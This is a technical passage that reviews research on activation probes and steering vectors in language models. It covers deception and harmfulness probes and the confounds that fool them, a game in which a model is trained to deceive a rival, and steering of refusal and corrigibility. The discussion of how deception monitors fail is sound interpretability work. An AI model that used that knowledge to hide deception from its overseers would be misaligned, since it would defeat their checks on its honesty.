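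*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which this ambiguity is complete. The prompt states a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, so a probe fitted on those trials could be measuring either. On rival trials they are always opposite, so a probe's AUROC for the secret bit is exactly 1 minus its AUROC for the prescribed answer.

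Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing the game until it deceived the rival on every test trial. A final-layer probe fitted on ally trials then scored an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit on rival trials, but a probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The secret bit was therefore still readable, although the first result alone could easily have suggested that the model had learned to hide it. The second probe may have been reading a retained copy of the prompt. It also had about twice as many examples, including labelled rival ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

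The ambiguous labels don't determine which feature the probe will follow. Two other models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and their probes, fitted on ally trials, scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials.

Published lie detectors have similar problems in more natural settings. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them, one in two versions. They asked language models factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once with a system prompt for a persona that answers falsely, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A probe can separate these answers just by detecting the persona prompt, so they also placed both answers under that prompt, so that only the answers differed.

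A further test set correctness against compliance with instructions. The model receives a question such as "What is 7+6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The AUROCs for ranking correct answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B include:

| What the probe was fitted on | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the persona prompt | Compliance test |
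|---|---|---|---|
| The same facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to tell the truth or to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after an honest or deceptive answer | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
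| Similar statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39 on the compliance test, so they gave more weight to compliance than to correctness. The exception scored 0.956 but got 0.000 on a test with personas who privately hold a false belief. This confound is unsurprising because developers train chat models both to be honest and to follow instructions.

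The probe in the fourth row had by far the largest training set, with 129,776 responses, and the worst compliance score. The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data include questions where following the instruction means giving a false answer, which breaks the correlation.

Instruction wording is a particularly strong confound. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) fitted about 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each probe used one pair of system prompts, such as "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and its deceptive counterpart, with the same facts following both prompts. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%.

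The bias formula explains this result. Each fact appears on both sides of the contrast, so its content cancels. Only the instructions differ, so the difference includes every peculiarity of their wording as well as the intention to deceive. A set of 200 facts therefore provides only one example of the contrast between honesty and deception.

False alarms are also evidence of confounds. *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, applied existing deception probes to sarcasm, "wrong answers only" games, and requests to recite or translate a deceptive line. The probes often flagged these as deceptive, although none of them involve an intention to mislead anyone.

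### A harmfulness probe that flags bread recipes

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied classifiers that use a model's activations to detect malicious requests. The classifiers were support vector machines trained on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. For each of seven models, they were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. On two sets of harmful prompts from other datasets, they detected between 0% and 43%.

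A confound probably explains why some of these scores were close to zero. The worst results came from classifiers fitted with ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful examples and Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, as the harmless ones. The unfamiliar harmful sets also consist mostly of instructions, so a classifier that had learned to tell questions from instructions would label nearly all of them harmless.

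Wang and colleagues tested what the classifiers had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious prompts while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers flagged most of these harmless rewrites as malicious, with an accuracy of only 8% to 37%. When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The classifiers also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

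The recovery after paraphrasing may not be due to the change in sentence pattern alone. GPT-4o did the first rewrite under instructions to use similar-sounding substitutes, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Paraphrasing would tend to repair such odd phrases as well as change the sentence pattern. The false alarms on alarming words don't have this problem.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was safe, the models classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful prompts correctly. But a naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the original datasets, so a probe's high accuracy on those datasets is poor evidence that it has found a representation of harm.

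### Confounds or different encodings?

Poor transfer has another possible explanation. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, point out that a model may encode the same concept differently in different environments. Ignoring sampling error, the direction fitted in environment *e* is then one of the following:

$$\text{confounds:}\quad v_e = \Delta_c w_c + \sum_{j\neq c}\Delta_j^{(e)}w_j \qquad\qquad \text{different encodings:}\quad v_e = \Delta_c\, w_c^{(e)}$$

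In the first case, the concept has one direction and the gaps in the other features change, which better-balanced data can fix. In the second, which can happen at the same time, the concept's own direction changes, and each environment may need a separate direction.

The usual evidence does not rule out confounds. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes for the correctness of a model's answers did worse on new datasets but worked well when refitted there. This shows that the information was still present, but refitting would also succeed if the probes were detecting only confounds specific to each dataset.

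Low cosines between environments are inconclusive too. Suppose the analyst with the honesty vector finds another dataset, in which honest answers are 25 tokens *longer* than lies. The new vector is $2w_{\text{honesty}} + 1.5w_{\text{length}}$, and its cosine with the old one is only 0.28 (an angle of 74°), even though the model encodes honesty identically in both datasets.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) fitted probes for answer correctness on seven tasks, from trivia to arithmetic, and found that most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. But questions that a model gets wrong also tend to be harder or more obscure, and what makes a question hard differs between biology and arithmetic. The low cosines may therefore partly reflect differences in difficulty, which weakens the paper's case that the geometry of truth differs across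 tasks.

The stronger evidence is that training on the other six tasks together still gave much worse results than training on the target task, as did the best linear combination of the other six probes. Averaging over tasks should dilute confounds specific to each one. But the probe trained on the target task can score higher by exploiting that task's own confounds. In the honesty example, the confounded direction scored 0.96 on its own dataset, while the correct one scored 0.92. A gap of that size would not indicate a different encoding, although a much larger one would be harder to dismiss.

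*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on different tasks. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes fitted on five types of true and false statements transferred well to one another. They scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, and on statements made after an instruction to be dishonest. But one probe fitted on all the domains together performed well on all of them, so there was a shared direction that the single-domain probes had not recovered.

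Ying and colleagues also argue that the ordinary cosine exaggerates the differences between probes, because it counts thousands of dimensions in which the activations barely vary. They weight the dimensions by the covariance Σ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(a,b) = \frac{a^\top\Sigma b}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma a}\,\sqrt{b^\top\Sigma b}}.$$

The correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

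To tell the two explanations apart, the analyst can balance the suspected confounds within each environment and refit the directions. If the directions now agree, confounds caused the difference, but if they still differ, the model may encode the concept differently in each environment. In the honesty example, matching lengths within each dataset would turn both vectors into $2w_{\text{honesty}}$. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) uses a similar design for probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Test prompts usually look like benchmark questions and ordinary prompts like casual chat, so the study adds tests in a casual format and ordinary requests in a benchmark format.

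Karlekar and colleagues instead left the imbalance in the training data and varied it at test time. They fitted directions for whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. In 95% of the training examples, singular subjects came in simple phrases and plural ones in phrases with a relative clause, such as "The boys that the father visits". The difference-in-means direction from layer 10 of GPT-2 was 93.3% accurate on data with the same pattern, 50.0% when the pattern was absent and 6.0% when it was reversed. These figures imply an accuracy of about 98% on examples that follow the training pattern and 1% on examples that break it, which means the direction measured almost nothing but sentence structure.

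This failure was mostly due to the confound, because a single direction fitted by Karlekar and colleagues' own method reached 90.9% on the data without the pattern. GPT-2 must therefore encode grammatical number similarly in both kinds of phrase. For harmful requests in Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding figure at layer 10 was only 70.7%, so the failure there could be due to the confound or to the model encoding harmfulness differently in the two kinds of request.

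They also propose a swap test for cases where the concept may have both a shared direction and an extra component for each environment. The analyst measures accuracy with the correct extra components, then swaps them between environments and measures it again. In semi-synthetic data with a known structure, swapping made almost no difference when the concept was entirely shared, but it lowered accuracy substantially when the environments had conflicting concept directions.

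In Jayabahu, refitting alone would have wrongly suggested that system prompts changed how Llama 3.1 8B represented the bit. Across 14 prompts, probes refitted for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, fitted under another prompt and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all of them. For the prompt with the largest gap between the two probes, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both were perfect on ally trials.

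If one direction works in every environment after balancing, the environments share an encoding that a linear probe can read. Failing to find such a direction is less informative, because an unidentified confound may still be the reason. On Gemma 4 31B, for example, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' confound tests, including the one for compliance, but scored only 0.171 when both answers appeared under the persona prompt.

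## Fitting methods that disagree, and directions that detect without controlling

A difference in means and a trained linear probe can give very different concept directions, even with the same unlimited, perfectly matched contrast set. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared the two methods for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks, three layers and two models. The median cosine between the two directions was about 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the typical angle was over 70°. More data would not remove most of this gap, because the two methods estimate different directions.

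### Filters and patterns

A probe's weights both pick up the concept and cancel noise. Suppose one microphone records a speaker with traffic in the background, and another, facing the street, records only the traffic. Subtracting the second recording from the first gives the clearest speech, so the street microphone gets a large negative weight even though the speaker's voice never reaches it.

Haufe and colleagues described this problem in neuroimaging in 2014 and distinguished a *filter* from a *pattern*. Fel and colleagues apply the distinction to concept directions. The filter is the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, and the pattern is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. For the microphones, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0).

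If both groups of activations are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, and their averages differ by δ, the best linear classifier has the weights

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Sigma w \propto \delta.$$

The inverse covariance reduces the weight on directions in which examples of the same class vary widely. If the noise is equal in all directions, *w* and δ point the same way, but otherwise they usually don't. Multiplying the weights by the covariance turns the filter back into the pattern, which for two classes is the difference in means. Brain researchers routinely use this conversion. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, for example, applies it to classifiers of brain connectivity. It also works on language models, where the converted weights of the 150 probes had a median cosine of 0.99 with the difference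 in means.

The unconverted weights depended on which questions were used for training. The median cosine between the two least similar of each probe's five versions was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the difference in means.

### A toy experiment with a known concept direction

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) demonstrate the difference with two-dimensional data in *Navigating Neural Space*. Examples without the concept are centred on the origin and examples with it on (1, 0), so the true concept direction is horizontal. Each example also has independent noise with variance σ² in each coordinate, plus a random amount of a "distractor" unrelated to the concept. The distractor lies along a line whose angle they vary.

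Suppose this line is at 45°, so that the distractor always raises or lowers both coordinates together, and σ² is 0.1. The vertical coordinate contains no information about the concept, but it does indicate how much of the distractor has got into the horizontal one. Pahde and colleagues prove that, for a line at an angle τ from the vertical, the scores vary least within each group when the weights are proportional to

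$$\left(1,\; -\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2+\cos^2\tau}\right).$$

With the values above, the filter is (1, −0.83), which is 40° from the concept direction. Its AUROC is 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the true direction. Choosing by AUROC would select the wrong one, even though this dataset has no confounds. Steering with the filter would lower the vertical coordinate by 0.83 for every unit of the concept it added.

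Regularisation moves a probe between these two extremes. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gives weights proportional to $(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\delta$. With λ = 0 this is the filter, and as λ grows it approaches the difference in means. In the example, λ = 1 reduces the angle from 40° to 17°. Fel and colleagues tested a similar family of directions on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which the background correlates with the species, and their results improved steadily as the direction approached the pattern. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares directions at a fixed side effect, which is a sensible control because a stronger push changes more than the target concept.

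Rescaling causes a different failure. Pahde and colleagues removed the rotating distractor and multiplied the horizontal coordinate by 1,000. The concept direction is still horizontal, and the difference in means still recovers it. But when a logistic probe is fitted without regularisation, its horizontal weight shrinks by a factor of 1,000, which leaves every example's score, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. If sampling error had given the original probe the weights (1, 0.05), an error of 3°, the new weights would be (0.001, 0.05), an error of 89°. Scaling all coordinates to a similar range before fitting prevents this, but Pahde and colleagues note that people often skip that step.

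They found the same trade-off in image classifiers. Their datasets were photographs of skin lesions with added timestamps, X-rays of hands with some images brightened, and synthetic birds with known parts. They took the true direction to be the change in activation when the concept is added to an image, which is also what a difference in means estimates. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the pattern had a higher cosine to this direction than the filter did on every dataset, while the filter generally separated the images better. The test therefore shows that patterns recover how the concept changes activations, but not that the network uses this direction.

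Measuring sensitivity along a filter can also be misleading about what a model uses. Pahde and colleagues built a two-dimensional classifier whose output didn't depend on the concept. Its measured sensitivity was always zero along the pattern, but along the filter it varied with the angle of the distractor. They still recommend filters when the only goal is to detect a concept.

The pattern does not correct for confounds. The distractor leaves the difference in means unbiased only because it is unrelated to the label. If it were related, a probe might partly cancel it or rely on it even more, as in the maximum-margin result of Kumar and colleagues.

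### Principal components and the centring fault

A principal component of paired differences can miss the concept altogether. The recipe given earlier finds the direction in which the differences extend furthest from zero, but standard software for principal component analysis (PCA) first subtracts the average of the data. The average of the paired differences is the difference in means, so this step removes it.

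For the four film reviews, the paired differences are (4, 2) and (8, −2). Without centring, their first principal component is (0.99, −0.11), which is close to the favourable axis. Centring subtracts their mean, (6, 0), and leaves (−2, 2) and (2, −2). The first component is then (0.71, −0.71), which is 45° from the axis and describes only how one pair of reviews differs from the other.

bamdad, in *Two bugs in repeng*, reports an extreme case in a software library for steering vectors. The positive prompt was always "Tell me about oceans." and the negative prompts used various baseline words. Writing $\bar h^-$ for the average negative activation, each centred difference is

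$$(h^+ - h_i^-) - (h^+ - \bar h^-) = -(h_i^- - \bar h^-).$$

The activation for the ocean prompt cancels, so the result contains no information about oceans. At every layer, the library's vector had an absolute cosine of 1.000 to the first principal component of the negative examples alone. Its split-half cosine was about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with about 0.98 for the difference in means. When the positive prompts also vary, some of the concept can remain after centring, because some pairs express it more strongly than others. bamdad does not claim that the library fails in that case.

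The library also used a randomised algorithm without fixing its random seed. For weak or abstract concepts, repeated runs on identical inputs gave vectors with cosine similarities to each other of only 0.52 to 0.90. Switching to the exact algorithm removes this variation.

PCA works best when the concept is one of the largest sources of variation. Few concepts affect a text as much as its language, which is probably why *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) could reliably change the output language of models from several families and sizes by adding a direction from PCA.

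### Detection and steering scores in AxBench

The largest comparison of fitting methods is still Wu and colleagues' 2025 study. They tested 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each model, with 144 training examples per concept. Some negative examples in the detection test used a related word in a different sense, which made them harder to classify.

For steering, a language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half. Averaged over layers and models, the results were:

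| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained to make the positive texts likely | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| PCA on differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
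| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA on the positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The difference in means and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference in means scored more than twice as high at steering. Each method used its own best steering strength for each concept, so a poor choice of strength can't explain the gap.

The two rows for sparse autoencoders are even clearer evidence that a direction can detect a concept well without steering well. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to split activations into thousands of features, each with its own direction. Choosing the feature with the best AUROC on the training examples, instead of the one whose description matched the concept, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

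Both PCA methods avoid subtracting the difference between the classes, but they have other problems. PCA on the positive examples finds the direction in which texts that all express the concept vary most. The other method pairs examples at random, so the concept's difference appears with both signs and centring doesn't remove it. But that difference is then only one of many sources of variation.

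Even the difference in means scored only 0.239 out of a possible 2, far below the score from asking for the concept in a prompt. It beat the probe, but both methods were weak, and the models tested were small even for 2025.

### Why good detection does not imply control

Let *B* be a measure of the model's behaviour, such as the log-probability of a favourable review, and let *g* be its gradient, which is the direction in activation space that raises *B* fastest. For a small push,

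$$B(h+\alpha v) \approx B(h) + \alpha\, g\cdot v.$$

The AUROC of *v* depends on how activations differ between texts, that is, on δ and Σ. The effect of steering depends on *g*, which comes from the later layers and isn't used by any of the three fitting recipes. A vector that detects the concept well can therefore have a *g*·*v* that is large, close to zero or negative.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tested whether this explains why probes steer poorly. For each concept, it identified the directions with the most capacity to affect later computation, then trained probes that could use only those directions. These probes steered much better than ordinary ones, often about as well as the difference in means. Their median classification accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes. Ordinary probes therefore seem to gain a few points of accuracy from directions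 that have little influence on the output and that make the probes worse at steering.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar gap by splitting a truth probe into sparse autoencoder features. When features were chosen using both the probe and data on how they activate, removing them changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times the rate for the features most aligned with the probe's weights.

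The gap between detection and control varies between concepts. For empathy, *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) found at most partial shifts in automated scores, even with interventions at every layer and a direction taken from the model as it wrote empathetic text. For language, by contrast, the PCA direction both identifies the language and changes it.

### Inverted steering vectors

A negative *g*·*v* means that adding a vector suppresses the concept it detects. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) showed in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* that this happens systematically in attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each layer has many heads and combines their output vectors.

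They fit a difference in means to the output of one head and call it an inverted steering vector if it satisfies three conditions, each with a threshold:

- It detects the concept. The AUROC, with positive examples expected to score higher, is at least $\beta_{\text{disc}}$.
- Steering has a large effect in the wrong direction. If *C*(α) is the average concept score at strength α, then $\max_{\alpha\le 0} C(\alpha) - \min_{\alpha\ge 0} C(\alpha)$ is at least $\beta_{\text{effect}}$.
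- The effect is consistent. The rank correlation between α and *C*(α) is at most $-\beta_{\text{mono}}$.

Only strengths that leave the model's output intact count. A regular steering vector meets the same conditions with the signs of both α and the correlation reversed.

Torop and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B on corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), wealth-seeking, myopia (preferring immediate rewards), refusal and truthfulness. For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, they steered every head that detected the concept well and selected three inverted and three regular vectors. One inverted vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen detected the concept with an AUROC of 0.97, but the rank correlation between steering strength and multiple-choice score was −1, and its effect was 0.5. The inverted vectors backfired on average, whereas earlier work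 had found vectors that backfired on a minority of inputs.

The inverted vectors were not rare. In Gemma, 529 head vectors passed the detection threshold across the five concepts. Among those with an effect of at least 0.3 and a rank correlation of at least 0.8 in absolute value, 42 were inverted and 52 were regular. For these Gemma heads, a high AUROC therefore gave little indication of which sign to use when steering.

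A made-up model with two heads shows how this can happen. The outputs of both heads, *a* and *b*, are 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and later layers compute 2*a* − *b*. The result is 1 with the concept and 0 without it. Each head detects the concept perfectly, but adding to *b* lowers the result. A real head might play this role if it limits how strongly other heads express the concept. (Torop and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause.)

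In the same toy model, adding equally to *a* and *b* raises the result, because *a* raises it more than *b* lowers it. Steering a whole layer should therefore invert less often than steering one head, and in Gemma it did. Of 91 layer vectors that passed the detection threshold, nine had a strong regular effect by the same criteria and none had a strong inverted one, with the largest inverted effect at 0.25. This is reassuring for the many methods that steer layer outputs, although the count covers only one model.

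### Finding the sign from later heads

Torop and colleagues also found a way to predict the right sign without generating text. They steer one head and observe other heads in later layers that detect the same concept. For a later head with vector *u* and output *z*, they compute

$$\kappa_\alpha = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[u\cdot(z_\alpha - z_0)\big]}{\mathrm{sd}(u\cdot z_0)},$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the output when the earlier head is steered with strength α. This is the change in the later head's concept score, measured in standard deviations. They fit a straight line to κ as α varies and average the slopes over all the later heads. A positive average means that later heads respond as if the concept were present, so the original sign is right. A negative average means that they respond as if it were absent, and the sign should be flipped.

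This score separated the 45 inverted vectors from the 45 regular ones with an AUROC of 0.91, and its sign was right for 82% of them. Among the 36 vectors with the strongest and most consistent effects, the AUROC was 0.99. Computing the score for 128 heads in Gemma takes about 2.6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 127 hours for generating steered answers.

They then used the score to correct Inference-Time Intervention, a popular method that steers the heads with the highest AUROC, all with the same sign. Flipping the sign for heads with negative scores improved the result in 27 of 30 experiments, which covered promoting and suppressing each concept in each model. The gains ranged from 0.9% to 138%.

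Without steering, Gemma scored 2.45 for refusal on a scale from 1 to 4. The original method barely changed this, giving 2.48 when promoting refusal and 2.46 when suppressing it. Leaving out the supposedly inverted heads gave 2.73 and 2.26, and flipping them gave 3.18 and 2.15. In the original method, the heads' effects had probably been cancelling each other out.

All three failures were in Qwen. When the goal was to suppress refusal, the original method lowered the score from 2.66 to 2.21, but the corrected version raised it slightly, to 2.72. An 82% success rate means nearly one sign in five is wrong, so the final combination is still worth checking on generated text.

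### Can different vectors have the same effect?

A vector that steers well may still contain large components that do nothing. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour therefore can't identify a unique direction for a concept. Let *J* be the matrix of derivatives of the model's logits, its scores for each possible next token, with respect to the activation. A small push changes the logits by approximately α*Jv*. If later layers ignore a direction $v_0$, then $Jv_0 = 0$ and

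$$J(v+\beta v_0) = Jv \quad\text{for every number }\beta.$$

Infinitely many vectors then have the same effect, and no behavioural test can single out one of them.

The algebra is correct, but it requires such a direction to exist. *J* also changes from prompt to prompt, so $v_0$ must be ignored on all of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number of ignored directions from the variation in activations over 200 prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, they find only 57 to 63 significant dimensions out of 4,096 and count the rest as ignored. However, activations from 200 prompts can't vary in more than 199 dimensions in any model. A direction in which activations vary little may also have a large effect when the model is steered along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the link between a direction's variation and its effect.

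Their main experiment measured five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama and Qwen 2.5 3B. They steered with a difference in means *v*, then steered again with a random perpendicular vector added to *v*. They compared the trait scores using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and treated scores as equivalent if *d* was below 0.2. The average *d* was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. Two identical conditions with 100 independent answers each would give about 0.11 by chance, so the added vector had no clear effect.

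But the added vector had length 1, while their formula doesn't rescale *v* to a fixed length. If *v* had length 10, the addition would turn it by less than 6°. The lack of a difference would then show only that a small change to the vector has a small effect.

A separate test used perpendicular vectors as long as *v*. Adding one to *v* moved the logits 54% to 84% as much as *v* had in Llama, and 85% to 105% as much in Qwen. These figures would be close to zero if the added vectors had no effect on later layers.

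Venkatesh and Kurapath nevertheless count this test as support, because replacing *v* with a random vector of the same length moved the logits even further. Adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as the random replacement did. However, *v* plus a perpendicular vector is one length away from *v*, whereas an unrelated random vector is about √2 lengths away. A model that responded equally to every direction would therefore give a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71. The ratios for Qwen were close to this, at 0.67 to 0.73. The lower ratios for Llama arose mostly because *v* affected the logits more than a random vector did.

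Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the difference in means with a principal component fitted on the same 50 prompt pairs. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but all trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. They conclude that very different vectors can be equivalent. Another explanation is that neither vector had much effect, which would also produce similar scores.

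These comparisons can't decide between the two explanations, because they are all between one steered output and another. A difference of 0.2 is evidence of equivalence if each vector moved the trait by 2 standard deviations, but not if each moved it by 0.2. The most extreme pair, for sentiment in Llama, points towards weak steering. With a cosine of −0.54, the principal component partly reverses the difference in means, so if sentiment depended mainly on that direction, the two should have pushed it in opposite ways. (The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, but they added it with the sign that gave this cosine.)

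Some results also contradict equivalence. When the researchers steered on prompts like those used to fit the vectors, the difference for truthfulness and agreeableness reached a Cohen's *d* of about 0.7. They attribute this to the high variance of the classifiers that scored these traits. But Cohen's *d* is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation, so more variance would make it smaller for the same difference in averages.

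Successful steering is evidence only about the part of a vector that later layers respond to, so it can't show that the rest of the vector belongs to the concept. Probes improve when they are restricted to influential directions, which is better evidence that such inert components exist in practice. Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments don't establish how large these components are.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

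*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) reports that the components whose representation of a task is most stable across text formats are mostly not the ones that make the model perform the task. An analyst who chooses a direction because it stays the same across formats may therefore choose one that doesn't control the model's behavior.

They studied seven relations between words, such as antonyms and translation. Each prompt gave a few solved examples and then a new word, in English, in another language or as multiple-choice questions. They ranked the attention heads of four Llama and Qwen models in two ways:

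- To find heads that drive the task, they scrambled the examples so that the model could no longer infer the relation. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much the correct answer became more likely. The summed outputs of the top heads form a *function vector*.
- To find heads that represent the relation stably, they looked for outputs that were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, regardless of format. The summed outputs of these heads form what they call a *concept vector*.

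The two rankings shared no heads in their top five in any model, and at most four in their top 20. For the same relation, the function vector from open-ended prompts was nearly perpendicular to the one from multiple-choice prompts.

To compare the vectors at steering, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three examples of antonyms followed by two translations into French. The unsteered models tended to continue with French, and the aim was to bring back the antonym. For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B initially gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The tokens that gained most were:

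| Format used to fit the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French, open-ended | beginnings of French words for "sweet", +31 and +27 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| English, multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

Across relations and models, function vectors generally had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects when the formats differed. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts captured the answer format as well as the relation. In a contrast set, the format would be a confound, but a model answering a multiple-choice prompt has to produce that format, starting with an opening bracket.

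Concept vectors also had almost no effect when the prompt gave no examples, though they could strengthen a relation that the prompt already contained. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the heads used to build these vectors may recognise a task while other heads carry it out, or that they may be a backup that the model doesn't normally need. The researchers selected heads that represented all seven relations at once, so they could have missed heads that are both stable and influential for just one. Still, an analyst who kept only vectors that agreed across formats would have discarded the ones that steered most strongly within a format.

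## Steering with a wrong direction

Suppose an estimated concept direction *v* makes an angle θ with the target direction *t*, and both have length 1. The estimate then splits into a correct part and an error:

$$v = \cos\theta\; t + \sin\theta\; e,$$

where *e* is a unit vector perpendicular to *t*. Steering with strength α adds α cos θ along the target and α sin θ along the error.

### Steering harder to restore the dose

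At 49°, the expected angle with 8 stories per side in the data of Scherbakov and colleagues, a push of strength 1 moves the activation only 0.66 along the target. The analyst sees a weak effect and will probably turn up the strength. To get the intended dose *a* along the target, α has to be *a*/cos θ, and the total push becomes

$$\alpha v = a\,t + a\tan\theta\; e.$$

The unintended push is therefore tan θ times the intended one. The earlier formula for the cosine gives tan θ directly, as

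$$\tan\theta \approx \sqrt{b^2 + r/n},$$

where *b* is the size of the confounds relative to the concept, *r* is the noise-to-signal ratio and *n* is the number of examples per side. For the cases worked out earlier, this gives:

| Estimate | Angle | Strength needed for a dose of 1 | Unintended push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 stories per side | 16° | 1.04 | 0.29 |
| Honesty vector confounded with length, unlimited data | 37° | 1.25 | 0.75 |
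| 8 stories per side | 49° | 1.52 | 1.15 |
| 1 story per side | 73° | 3.4 | 3.3 |

With 8 stories per side, restoring the dose pushes the activation further along the error than along the target. Adding the raw difference in means, without rescaling it to length 1, already gives the full dose along the target, but it also causes the same unintended push along the error.

### Random errors and confounds

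The damage from an unintended push depends on where it points. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of some other behaviour *k*, such as the length of an answer. Steering changes that behaviour by about

$$\Delta B_k \approx a\,\big(g_k\cdot t + \tan\theta\; g_k\cdot e\big).$$

The first term is a side effect of the target direction, so it would remain even if the estimate were perfect. The second comes from the error *e*. If *e* points in a random direction in a space with *d* dimensions, its component along any particular direction is typically about 1/√*d* of its length, or 1/64 for an activation with 4,096 entries. A confound, by contrast, points along a feature that the model represents and may well use.

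In the honesty example, raising honesty by 2 units with the confounded vector also lowers the length coordinate by 1.5 units. At 0.06 units per token, that corresponds to an answer 25 tokens shorter, assuming that later layers treat the change like a natural difference in length. A random error of the same size, spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, would typically change the length coordinate by 0.02 units, or less than half a token.

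Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, provide some evidence for this difference. They steered Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with difference-in-means vectors, and a language model scored the answers on 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Random directions changed these scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. This control was small and used a single random seed, but the fitted vectors had much larger effects. Steering one behaviour with them significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested, and the median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points.

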